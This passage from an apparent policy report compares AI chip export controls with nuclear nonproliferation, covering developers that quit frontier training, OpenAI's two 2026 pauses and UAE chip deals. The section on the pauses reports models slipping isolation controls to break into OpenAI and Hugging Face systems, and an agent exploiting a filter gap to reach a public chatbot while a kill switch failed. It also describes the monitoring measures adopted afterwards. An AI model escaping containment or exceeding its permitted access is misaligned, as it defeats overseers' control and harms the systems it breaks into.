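At the fastest rate, even a developer that could add no chips would make up a tenfold disadvantage in about seven months, so controls would have little effect on when it reached a given level of capability.

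The model assumes that both developers learn of better methods at the same time, spend the same share of their computing power on training and use their chips equally well. All three assumptions favor the developer that is behind. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, and finding new ones takes computing power for experiments. If the follower's methods improved only twofold a year instead of threefold, the 1.3 years in the first example would become 1.7. Leaders might widen this difference by using their own unreleased models for AI research. Distillation helps the follower. If it halved the computing power needed to train an equally good model, losing it would add ln 2 / ln 6 years, or between four and five months.

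The same arithmetic, with slightly different inputs, can check the lags that Epoch AI and Raschka measured, which are how long ago an American model reached the current Chinese level. If the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year and methods improve by a factor of a each year, the lag in years is ln R / ln(4 × a). The national shares of 70 and 10 percent make R equal to 7, which gives a lag of about nine months if a is 3, six months if it is 10 and four months if it is 60. The measured lags of three to seven months therefore need no further explanation if methods improve about tenfold a year. If they improve only threefold, Chinese developers have done better than the chips in China would suggest, and the obvious reasons are rented computing power and distillation. In that case, the November rule and the new safeguards could set them back considerably.

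As long as c × a is greater than 1, t is finite, so the developer eventually reaches any fixed level of ability, even if its stock of chips slowly shrinks. With a at 3, a developer that lost a fifth of its chips every year and replaced none would still make up a tenfold gap in 2.6 years. A government worried about a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, can therefore use chip controls to delay a Chinese model with that ability, but not to prevent one. The delay is useful if the government uses it to prepare defenses or reach an agreement.

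Keeping up with the frontier is harder. In the example where the leader's computing power grows twice as fast, the time a developer needs to reach the leader's latest level grows by almost five months every year. At some point the developer can reasonably be described as excluded from frontier AI, even though its own models improve every year. It has not abandoned frontier development, because it would still train a frontier model if it had the chips.

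### Other suppliers and Chinese chips

Moonshot is the most exposed of the large Chinese developers because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. According to Constantin, it has stepped up efforts to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting in Europe would help only a little, because the November rule covers data centers everywhere, so a European operator would also need a license to serve Moonshot above the limit. Z.AI is better placed because it has its own data center, which uses Chinese chips and is partly running. Alibaba says it will train its next model on Chinese chips, and DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some of its training.

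Wei Sun thinks Chinese chips can handle some of the work of running models, but not yet frontier training, which still needs the most advanced processors. Sun also thinks the gap with American companies could widen over the next two years as they install Nvidia's newer processors. Supply is also limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Neither figure is a reliable measure of output, because the first comes from an official defending the controls and the second is a plan. Even 600,000 is far below the millions of more powerful chips that Nvidia sells in a year.

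To help close this gap, the Chinese government set up the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. It has also discouraged companies from buying the American chips still available to them. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which chipmakers and many other industries need and whose supply it dominates.

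Chinese chipmakers also depend on foreign suppliers, and China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, according to research that Stewart summarizes. Another American rule on chipmaking machines or memory could therefore slow the switch to domestic chips just as companies come to rely on them.

Some smaller Chinese start-ups have stopped training large models, but Z.AI, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba have not, and none of the four has announced plans to stop. The people who told reporters about the delays described later releases and a search for other chips. China's official goal since 2017 has been to lead the world in AI by 2030.

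### Did the controls make China want its own chips?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China should keep its access to Nvidia chips. One common argument is that export controls give China a reason to become self-sufficient in chips and then help it do so. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and experience to improve its chips. Engineers who once wrote software for Nvidia's chips rewrite it for Chinese ones. After a few years, the United States has lost both its sales and its influence. Huang would profit from those sales, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

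Nuclear history offers some support for this complaint. Stumpf made a similar one about the American decision to stop supplying South Africa's research reactor, and Petrovics found that coercion sometimes led states to speed up their weapons programs.

Defenders of the controls can answer that China wanted its own chips long before October 2022. It created its national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to replace many imports, including chips, with domestic products. If the Chinese government was already determined to become independent, selling China more chips would have given its AI companies more computing power in the meantime without changing that goal. The same question of timing arises with South Africa, where the fuel cutoff may have come after the bomb program began.

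The reply is convincing about the government and less so about the companies. Before the controls, Chinese AI developers mostly preferred Nvidia, despite the government's plans, because its chips were better and its software was familiar. The controls gave them a commercial reason to switch. It is hard to imagine Alibaba deciding to train its next model on Chinese chips if it could have freely bought Nvidia's newest ones. The controls therefore probably sped up a policy that the government had already chosen and companies had been slow to follow.

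Lifting the controls now would probably not reverse this. When Washington allowed sales of weaker Nvidia chips in 2025, Chinese officials told companies to avoid them. The Chinese government was willing to turn down chips its own developers wanted, accepting slower progress for a while in return for a supply that no one can cut off. That would make it harder for the United States to trade chips for limits on Chinese AI, even if it wanted to.

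So far the United States has not tried to trade chips for an end to frontier training in China. In the nuclear cases, it told Taiwan exactly which work to end if Taiwan wanted to keep its reactor fuel, and it lifted nuclear sanctions on South Africa after that country joined the NPT. The stated purpose of the November rule is to make it harder for Chinese developers to train advanced models. The rule lets officials approve individual data centers, but it does not offer developers more chips for stopping, so a Chinese company that gave up frontier AI would have no assurance of getting anything in return.

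## Companies that stopped training frontier models

At least six smaller companies in the United States, Germany and China stopped training frontier models between March 2024 and the spring of 2025, though no leading Chinese developer has quit because of chip controls. These cases are the closest evidence on whether a shortage of computing power can make a developer give up. A lack of money seems to have mattered more than a lack of chips, and in four of the six cases important researchers moved to a larger company that was still training. OpenAI, which is far richer than any of the six, stopped part of its training twice in 2026 and restarted within weeks each time.

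### Six companies that left

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with two partners. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and it planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. In March 2024 it announced a model that, by its own account, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for the right to use its models. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection turned to selling AI systems to businesses. White told TechCrunch that November that the company was no longer competing to build the next generation of models.

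Two more American companies made similar deals that summer. Adept, which was building AI agents to operate office software, had raised more than $400 million. In June Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and much of its staff. Adept said that continuing to train its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. In August Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and hired about 30 of the start-up's 130 employees. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. Character.AI said that many more trained models were now available from other developers, so it would use some of them and concentrate on its product. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times in October that frontier training had become too expensive even for a start-up with a very large budget.

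Without such a deal, Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a rival to OpenAI, turned in September 2024 to software that helps governments and companies use AI models, including other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment. The company kept a research team, which worked on smaller models.

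In China, the investor Kai-Fu Lee said in January 2025 that his company, 01.AI, would stop training very large models and leave them to big technology companies. Much of the team that had trained its models joined Alibaba, which set up a joint laboratory with 01.AI. 01.AI continued with smaller models and soon began selling businesses systems built around DeepSeek's models. Baichuan, whose founder Wang Xiaochuan had raised 5 billion yuan (about $690 million) in July 2024, withdrew more gradually. In the spring of 2025, Wang told employees that the company had spread itself too thin and would concentrate on medicine. Several co-founders left around this time. That August, Baichuan released a medical model built on one of Alibaba's free models, so it avoided the most expensive stage of training.

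None of the six has since released a frontier model of its own, though some of their people have returned to frontier development elsewhere. In August 2025, Suleyman's new division at Microsoft released a large model trained on about 15,000 H100s, and in November it set up a team to work toward superintelligence. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

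### Too few chips or too little money?

Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha were legally free to buy chips. Their problem was that staying at the frontier requires buying far more of them every year. At $2 an hour per chip, a low price at the time, Inflection's planned cluster would have cost about $385 million a year to rent. If Inflection had kept pace with leaders whose computing power grew fourfold a year, and each dollar had bought 40 percent more computing power every year, the second year would have cost about $1.1 billion. The two-year total of nearly $1.5 billion, not counting researchers' pay, is more than Inflection raised in 2023. Its chatbot, Pi, was free and had about six million monthly users.

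Chips may have mattered more at 01.AI. Lee told Bloomberg in November 2023 that the company had borrowed money to stock up on chips before American rules tightened, and that it had enough for about 18 months. That supply would have lasted until the spring of 2025, a few months after he gave up on very large models. Still, Lee said training the company's best model, Yi-Lightning, cost only about $3 million and used 2,000 chips. 01.AI could evidently afford a run of that size, but it was unlikely to earn enough to pay for much larger ones.

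The Chinese press used to group six start-ups as the country's "AI tigers". All six faced the same chip controls, but only 01.AI and Baichuan stopped training frontier models, while Z.AI, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun continued. Three well-funded American start-ups quit during the same period, though they faced no chip controls. These cases are too few to estimate how much the controls contributed, but they show that controls were neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to quit.

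Free models from rivals probably contributed more to these exits. A start-up that trains the fifth-best model has little to sell if the third-best is free to download, and it can download that model too. Character.AI, 01.AI and Baichuan all ended up relying on models that other companies had trained. DeepSeek trained its V3 model despite the chip controls and released it for free, which made it easier for other Chinese companies to stop training their own. The exits are limited evidence about a general halt, because each of these companies stopped while others were still training models it could use.

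Adept and Character.AI come closest to exclusion as defined here, since both said they could not comfortably finance their original plans. 01.AI is also close to exclusion, though the chip controls may have been a second cause. Aleph Alpha and Baichuan are harder to classify, because each still had money but saw a better use for it. Inflection comes closest to abandonment, because it had money, chips on order and a competitive model when its leaders left. However, they left to train larger models at Microsoft.

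Scarce computing power can therefore make a company stop training frontier models, chiefly by making the next model too expensive. This evidence doesn't show that scarcity would make a country stop. When 01.AI's researchers moved to Alibaba, China lost a frontier developer, but its ability to train frontier models hardly fell and may have grown, because the researchers joined a richer company with more chips. Large companies can also respond to a shortage by limiting new customers instead of stopping training. In September 2026, when demand for its new model Astra strained its computing capacity, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 monthly plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

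### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

Two events led to the first pause. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model at that level as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

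On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many research tasks involving Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers isolated training runs more strictly from the internet and from one another. Automated monitors began to check the models' internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more thorough investigators. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false, they were expected to pause the work. Monitoring increased the computation needed for the work it covered by about 20 percent, and OpenAI acknowledged that the security changes had brought great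 cost and delay.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a few days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that it softened that commitment in February. OpenAI judged on September 1 that Astra, the model whose abilities had helped cause its pause, had reached the critical level. It added stronger safeguards and had released Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after announcing the pause.

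The second pause began after an escape on September 20. An AI agent training on a search task could not reach a search engine directly, so it exploited a gap in OpenAI's internet filter to contact a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and it reached a human reviewer three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed. OpenAI considered the escape less serious than the one in July but stopped more work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of tools by them, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other companies kept running.

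OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1 after adding safeguards and cutting the training off from the internet, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It planned a new run, with more measures to keep the model to its task, rather than restarting the one in which the agent escaped. The report does not mention the large run that had been on hold since August. Three weeks after the restart, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so the restart did not mean that every known kind of problem was solved.

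OpenAI has since made stopping easier. In September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In November the company published safeguards that include a system for cutting off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Training also stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet.

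Both stops were pauses, because OpenAI intended from the start to resume once it had repaired its defenses. It also had strong reasons not to wait longer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote at the end of November that the September pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026). Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year in November but had not grown since September, with Anthropic adding to the pressure.

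The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither covered all of OpenAI's training. The best Chinese open-weight model was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in November, so OpenAI could have stopped all training for those 25 days and still been ahead of that model. OpenAI had no comparable lead over Anthropic or Google. A company in that position can pause for a few weeks and stay at the frontier, but it would probably lose its place there if it paused for a year.

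### What happens when one developer leaves

The second of the four conditions that helped nuclear programs end was that each program had a single owner. Frontier AI has about a dozen owners. In the United States they are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. In China they are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Tencent. Others, such as MiniMax, StepFun and the French company Mistral, could be included, since no clear line separates a developer near the frontier from one that has fallen behind.

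When a company stops training frontier models, most of what it had goes to other developers. Researchers from Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI went to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Alibaba respectively, all of which still train large models. Other companies rent the chips it was renting. Its customers also move to other developers, and the company often becomes a customer itself, as Character.AI did when it began using other developers' models.

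Suppose six developers of equal size share the market and each spends half its revenue on training. If one leaves and its customers split evenly among the other five, each of the five has 20 percent more revenue and can spend 20 percent more on its next model. Total spending on training stays the same, and the frontier may advance faster because each remaining developer has a larger budget. The effect would be weaker if some customers stopped using AI, or if the remaining companies kept the extra revenue as profit because they had one fewer rival.

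When a company leaves a profitable market, its customers and researchers can move to competitors, which makes staying more attractive for the companies that remain. States that gave up nuclear weapons did not have this effect on other states. Sweden's program had no customers to lose to another country, and few of its weapons scientists moved to a rival program. Argentina and Brazil gave up their programs together, and each had less reason to want a bomb once the other had stopped.

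Anthropic also cut back its training, but it does not seem to have done so in response to OpenAI's pauses, so its decisions are weak evidence that restraint can spread. In 2026, after escapes by its own models, it stopped non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. It later postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by six weeks, and said that no incident had caused the delay.

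Companies also write their safety rules with one another in mind. Since 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to relax some of its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. This is understandable for a company that fears losing customers to a less careful competitor, but it means that one company's lapse can lead another to relax its rules. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the summer of 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake, but pointed out that no formal agreement made anyone in AI slow down.

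### Could a government stop them all?

A dozen companies in two countries might be easier to stop than the 17 states that launched nuclear weapons programs. Diplomats had to persuade or pressure those sovereign states one at a time. An American law would bind seven of the twelve developers at once, and a researcher who left one of them could not continue the work at a nearby competitor that also had to stop. The government could also act through the few companies that supply the developers' chips and run their data centers, without dealing with the developers directly.

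The American government has already intervened in narrower ways. In June 2026 it suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. In December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The agency had to contact only those two companies. In August members of Congress were also pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

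This is a strong argument that a government could stop frontier training within its borders, and it makes the number of companies seem like less of an obstacle. Some companies would even welcome rules that applied to all of them. Altman and Brockman want shared safety standards partly so that a more cautious company doesn't lose out to its competitors.

A government might not want to ban frontier training. Nobody lost a profitable business when de Klerk closed South Africa's bomb program, but both developers and cloud providers would resist a training ban. Microsoft, Amazon and Google train models themselves, and all three have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. A ban would be expensive but not impossible, since governments have closed profitable industries before.

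A ban by the United States or China alone would also leave the other country's developers (seven American, five Chinese) free to continue. Customers and some researchers would then have reason to move to those developers, as they now move between companies, though language, visas and export laws would slow them down. The first government to act would be in the same position as a company that quits while its competitors continue.

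## The United Arab Emirates: conditions attached to reactors and to AI chips

A government that can't stop developers abroad by law can still attach conditions to what it sells them, as the United States did with the uranium it sold to Sweden. The United Arab Emirates has made two bargains of this kind. In 2009 it renounced uranium enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation. Since 2023 its leading AI company, G42, has dropped Chinese hardware suppliers and gained access to American chips. The first bargain ruled out the steps that can lead to a bomb, but the second left the Emirates free to train models. A supplier could perhaps sell chips in return for a promise not to train frontier models.

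### A promise not to enrich uranium

In early 2008 the Emirates announced that they wanted nuclear power but would buy their fuel abroad instead of enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. They signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in January 2009. The two governments then renegotiated it, mainly to make this policy a legal obligation, and signed the new version in May. Article 7 provides that the Emirates "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" or carry out any activity there related to enrichment or reprocessing (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009). No partner of the United States had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type before.

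Another article restricts what the Emirates may do with American material and equipment. Article 7 is broader because it covers the whole country, whoever supplied the equipment. The Emirates could not avoid it by buying centrifuges elsewhere and arguing that no American uranium had passed through them.

In return, American companies could export reactors and fuel to the Emirates, and the United States promised to "endeavor" to keep the fuel supply reliable. If the Emirates broke Article 7, the United States could stop cooperating, end the agreement with 90 days' notice and demand its material and equipment back, at fair market value. The agreement lasts 30 years, but Article 7 continues for as long as American material or equipment remains in the country. Before American exports could begin, the Emirates also had to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

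In December 2009 the Emirates ordered four reactors for about $20 billion from a South Korean group, which had beaten French and American-Japanese bidders. The agreement with Washington still mattered because the Korean design relied on American technology and parts. The first reactor at Barakah, on the Gulf coast, began supplying electricity in 2020, and the fourth entered commercial operation in 2024. Together they can meet about a quarter of the country's electricity demand.

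The Emirates have so far kept their commitment not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and they have no known plant for either. They gave up fairly little, because they had no enrichment program to abandon and, with four reactors, would probably pay more to enrich their own uranium than to buy fuel.

The question could now reopen because the agreement promises the Emirates terms at least as favorable as those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. In July 2026 President Trump announced a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the Saudi agreement does not require the Additional Protocol and offers the Saudis a way to enrich uranium up to 20 percent. A two-year study will consider an enrichment plant that Americans would build and operate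 on Saudi soil. The association opposes the deal and notes in *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

*US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reported on December 1 that the Senate would vote within days on whether to block the agreement. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, *US-Saudi nuclear deal*, warns that the Emirates may then want to enrich uranium too. The equal-terms clause would not automatically allow them to do so. They could ask for details of the Saudi terms and for talks about amending their own, and the United States would find it awkward to refuse the Emirates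 what it had just offered Saudi Arabia.

### Chips in return for leaving Chinese suppliers

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of the president. The company used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

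A much larger deal followed in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus, which will be the largest outside the United States. It will include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia, OpenAI and other American companies. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The Emirates promised to keep the chips from being diverted and to finance American data centers at least as large as their own.

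The chips came more slowly. Smith wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the Emirates under the Biden administration, and had received licenses in September for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Later in November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). That is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had reportedly expected. Assuming 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 7 percent of Stargate UAE's planned capacity.

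In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licenses for AI chips going to Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, or eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Other buyers in the Emirates still need a license. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts G42 and Core42 only until April 6, 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep the exemption. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear G42 could rent its computing power to China. The November 2026 rule on rented chips should limit that risk.

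Nvidia said in October that the conflict with Iran had not changed its plans in the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). The campus was still unfinished in November. Most of the published figures are for promised or permitted computing power, so it is hard to tell how much G42 actually has.

### The models the Emirates went on to train

The AI bargain restricts whom G42 buys from and who may use its chips. The July rule sets no limit on the size or abilities of the models that Emirati institutions train, though general American export rules on dangerous uses and users still apply. Parts of the 2024 and 2025 agreements are not public and could contain a limit, but any such limit has not stopped Emirati institutions from openly training models.

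The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The model has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Multiplying these two numbers by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating the calculations used in training, gives 3.8 × 10^24. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, the leading model of the time, or about five times as many. The largest of the institute's Falcon-H1 models, released in May 2025, has 34 billion weights and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the same rule, it took 3.7 × 10^24 calculations, almost the same number as Falcon 180B. Grok 4, released two months later, took about 135 times as many by Epoch AI's estimate. Partly because the institute had turned to small, efficient models, the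 Emirates had fallen far behind the frontier without promising to stay away from it.

In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model. They built it on one of Alibaba's free models, so G42 was still relying on Chinese AI after giving up Chinese hardware. That December MBZUAI released K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights that it had trained from scratch.

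The lack of a limit on training will matter more as the campus grows. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so 35,000 of them could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about six months if they ran at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. A full 1-gigawatt cluster would hold about 500,000 of these chips and could train the same model in about two weeks. American companies will probably use most of the chips, but G42's share could be enough for a serious attempt at a large model.

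### Selling chips for a promise not to train

Two proposals would use chip sales to influence how other countries develop AI. The researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed one of them, "Chips for Peace", in 2024, taking the name from the Atoms for Peace program. In Hatz's summary, member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and jointly withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that stayed out.

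Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" is modeled on the NPT. A country could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency found that it followed common safety rules. Belfield would introduce the controls in stages. Manufacturers would first give each chip an identity number and record every sale in a registry. Auditors would then make random checks on who held the chips. Later chips would contain security hardware, such as a device that checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal. Members would not refuse chips to countries outside the agreement until the last stage.

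Both proposals would let members keep training frontier models under supervision, much as the NPT allows enrichment under safeguards. A bargain modeled on Article 7 would go further, because the buyer would promise not to train any model above a certain size on its territory, whichever country's chips it used.

The size limit could be set as an amount of computation. According to Belfield, 10^26 calculations had become the standard threshold for extra government scrutiny by 2024. The largest Falcon models used about a twenty-fifth of that, so the Emirates could have accepted such a limit without canceling any existing work. They could have kept training models in Arabic or for particular industries, and used foreign models for other purposes.

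For many countries this would be a good exchange. An Emirati hospital or oil company needs a capable model, but the model doesn't have to be trained in Abu Dhabi, just as the uranium for Barakah's reactors doesn't have to be enriched there. A country that gave up frontier training would save billions of dollars and could use its chips to run models.

The supplier would also have considerable leverage. Belfield compares training AI models to enriching uranium, since both need a scarce input that governments can control, and argues that chips are the easier input to control. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer has to keep ordering new ones. If the buyer broke a promise, the supplier could refuse the next order without having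 to recover chips it had already sold.

The chips could help enforce the promise. Belfield suggests limiting how fast exported chips can exchange data, which would make them hard to combine into a cluster for frontier training but leave them useful for running models. Such chips would be roughly equivalent to the low-enriched uranium that the 2009 agreement lets the Emirates buy. The limit would have to be stricter than the H800's, which did not stop DeepSeek from training V3.

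### Would the supplier ask, and would the buyer trust it?

The United States had the chance to ask for such a promise and did not. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) links the July rule to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy toward Iran and to revenue for American companies. Private interests may also matter. Under the rule, the United States promises to look favorably on chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor. MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. Even if that connection had no influence, a limit on training would compete with several other things the United States wants from the Emirates.

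The Saudi agreement suggests that nuclear conditions can weaken for similar reasons. The Emirati terms became known as the "gold standard" for nuclear cooperation. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, Menton (2026) urges Congress to question the Saudi deal's unusual features. In both of its 2026 Gulf deals, the United States seems to prefer American control to a ban. Saudi Arabia may get an enrichment plant that Americans operate, and G42 may keep its chips by becoming an American company.

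Some sellers might accept a limit on training. Nvidia would lose sales if fewer countries tried to build frontier models, but OpenAI and Microsoft might welcome customers who promised not to compete with them. The American government might also change its mind and support a limit if it saw frontier training in the Gulf as a threat.

Competition from China is a more lasting problem, although China has few chips to spare for now. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of older AI chips to buyers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, without much success. If Chinese production grows enough to supply the Gulf, the Emirates could ask Huawei for chips without making the promise. Access to American models alone is an even weaker offer, because Chinese companies already give capable models away, as K2 Think demonstrates. Those free models also give a country less reason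 to train its own, so they could encourage restraint while weakening American influence.

The buyer would have to trust the supplier for decades. The June 2026 suspension of access to Anthropic's models was brief, but a country that had dismissed its own training teams would have had only older or open models left to use. G42's current approval lasts nine months. In November, after Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia, leading members of both parties urged Congress to pass stricter chip controls. Hancock quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who expects the Gulf deals to survive because they are based on agreements between governments.

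Nuclear fuel is safer to depend on because several countries sell it and a power company can store enough to run a reactor for years. Chips a country already owns would also keep working after a dispute, unless the supplier could switch them off. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop without regular approval from another party. Such chips would make the buyer's promise easier to enforce but also give the buyer more reason to fear the supplier. A contract could reduce that fear by requiring several parties to agree before anyone switched off a chip, and by copying the 2009 agreement's notice period and compensation.

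Buyers would also compare their terms with their neighbors'. Hatz notes that critics accuse clubs of advanced countries of deepening global inequality, a complaint they also make about the nuclear regime. Belfield writes that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their access to chips. An equal-terms clause would make it easier for buyers to promise not to train frontier models, since none would give up more than its neighbor. Under the same clause, if the United States let one buyer train such models, it would soon have to negotiate with the others.

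The closer a country already was to developing frontier AI, the more it would want in return for giving it up. The Emirates would give up an option they have barely used, as they did with enrichment. South Korea, which is trying to catch up, would ask for much more. A company such as Moonshot would have to give up its main business in return for chips that the United States could later refuse to sell.

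## A draft treaty to halt the race to superintelligence

A country might be more willing to promise not to train frontier models if the country selling it chips made the same promise. As of December 2026, no treaty commits any country to this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps don't limit the size of the models the companies train.

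In July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the U.S. government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

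The United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not cover training AI models. In talks with US officials in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation. That dispute is about how to compete in AI rather than whether to stop.

### Limits on training, chips and research

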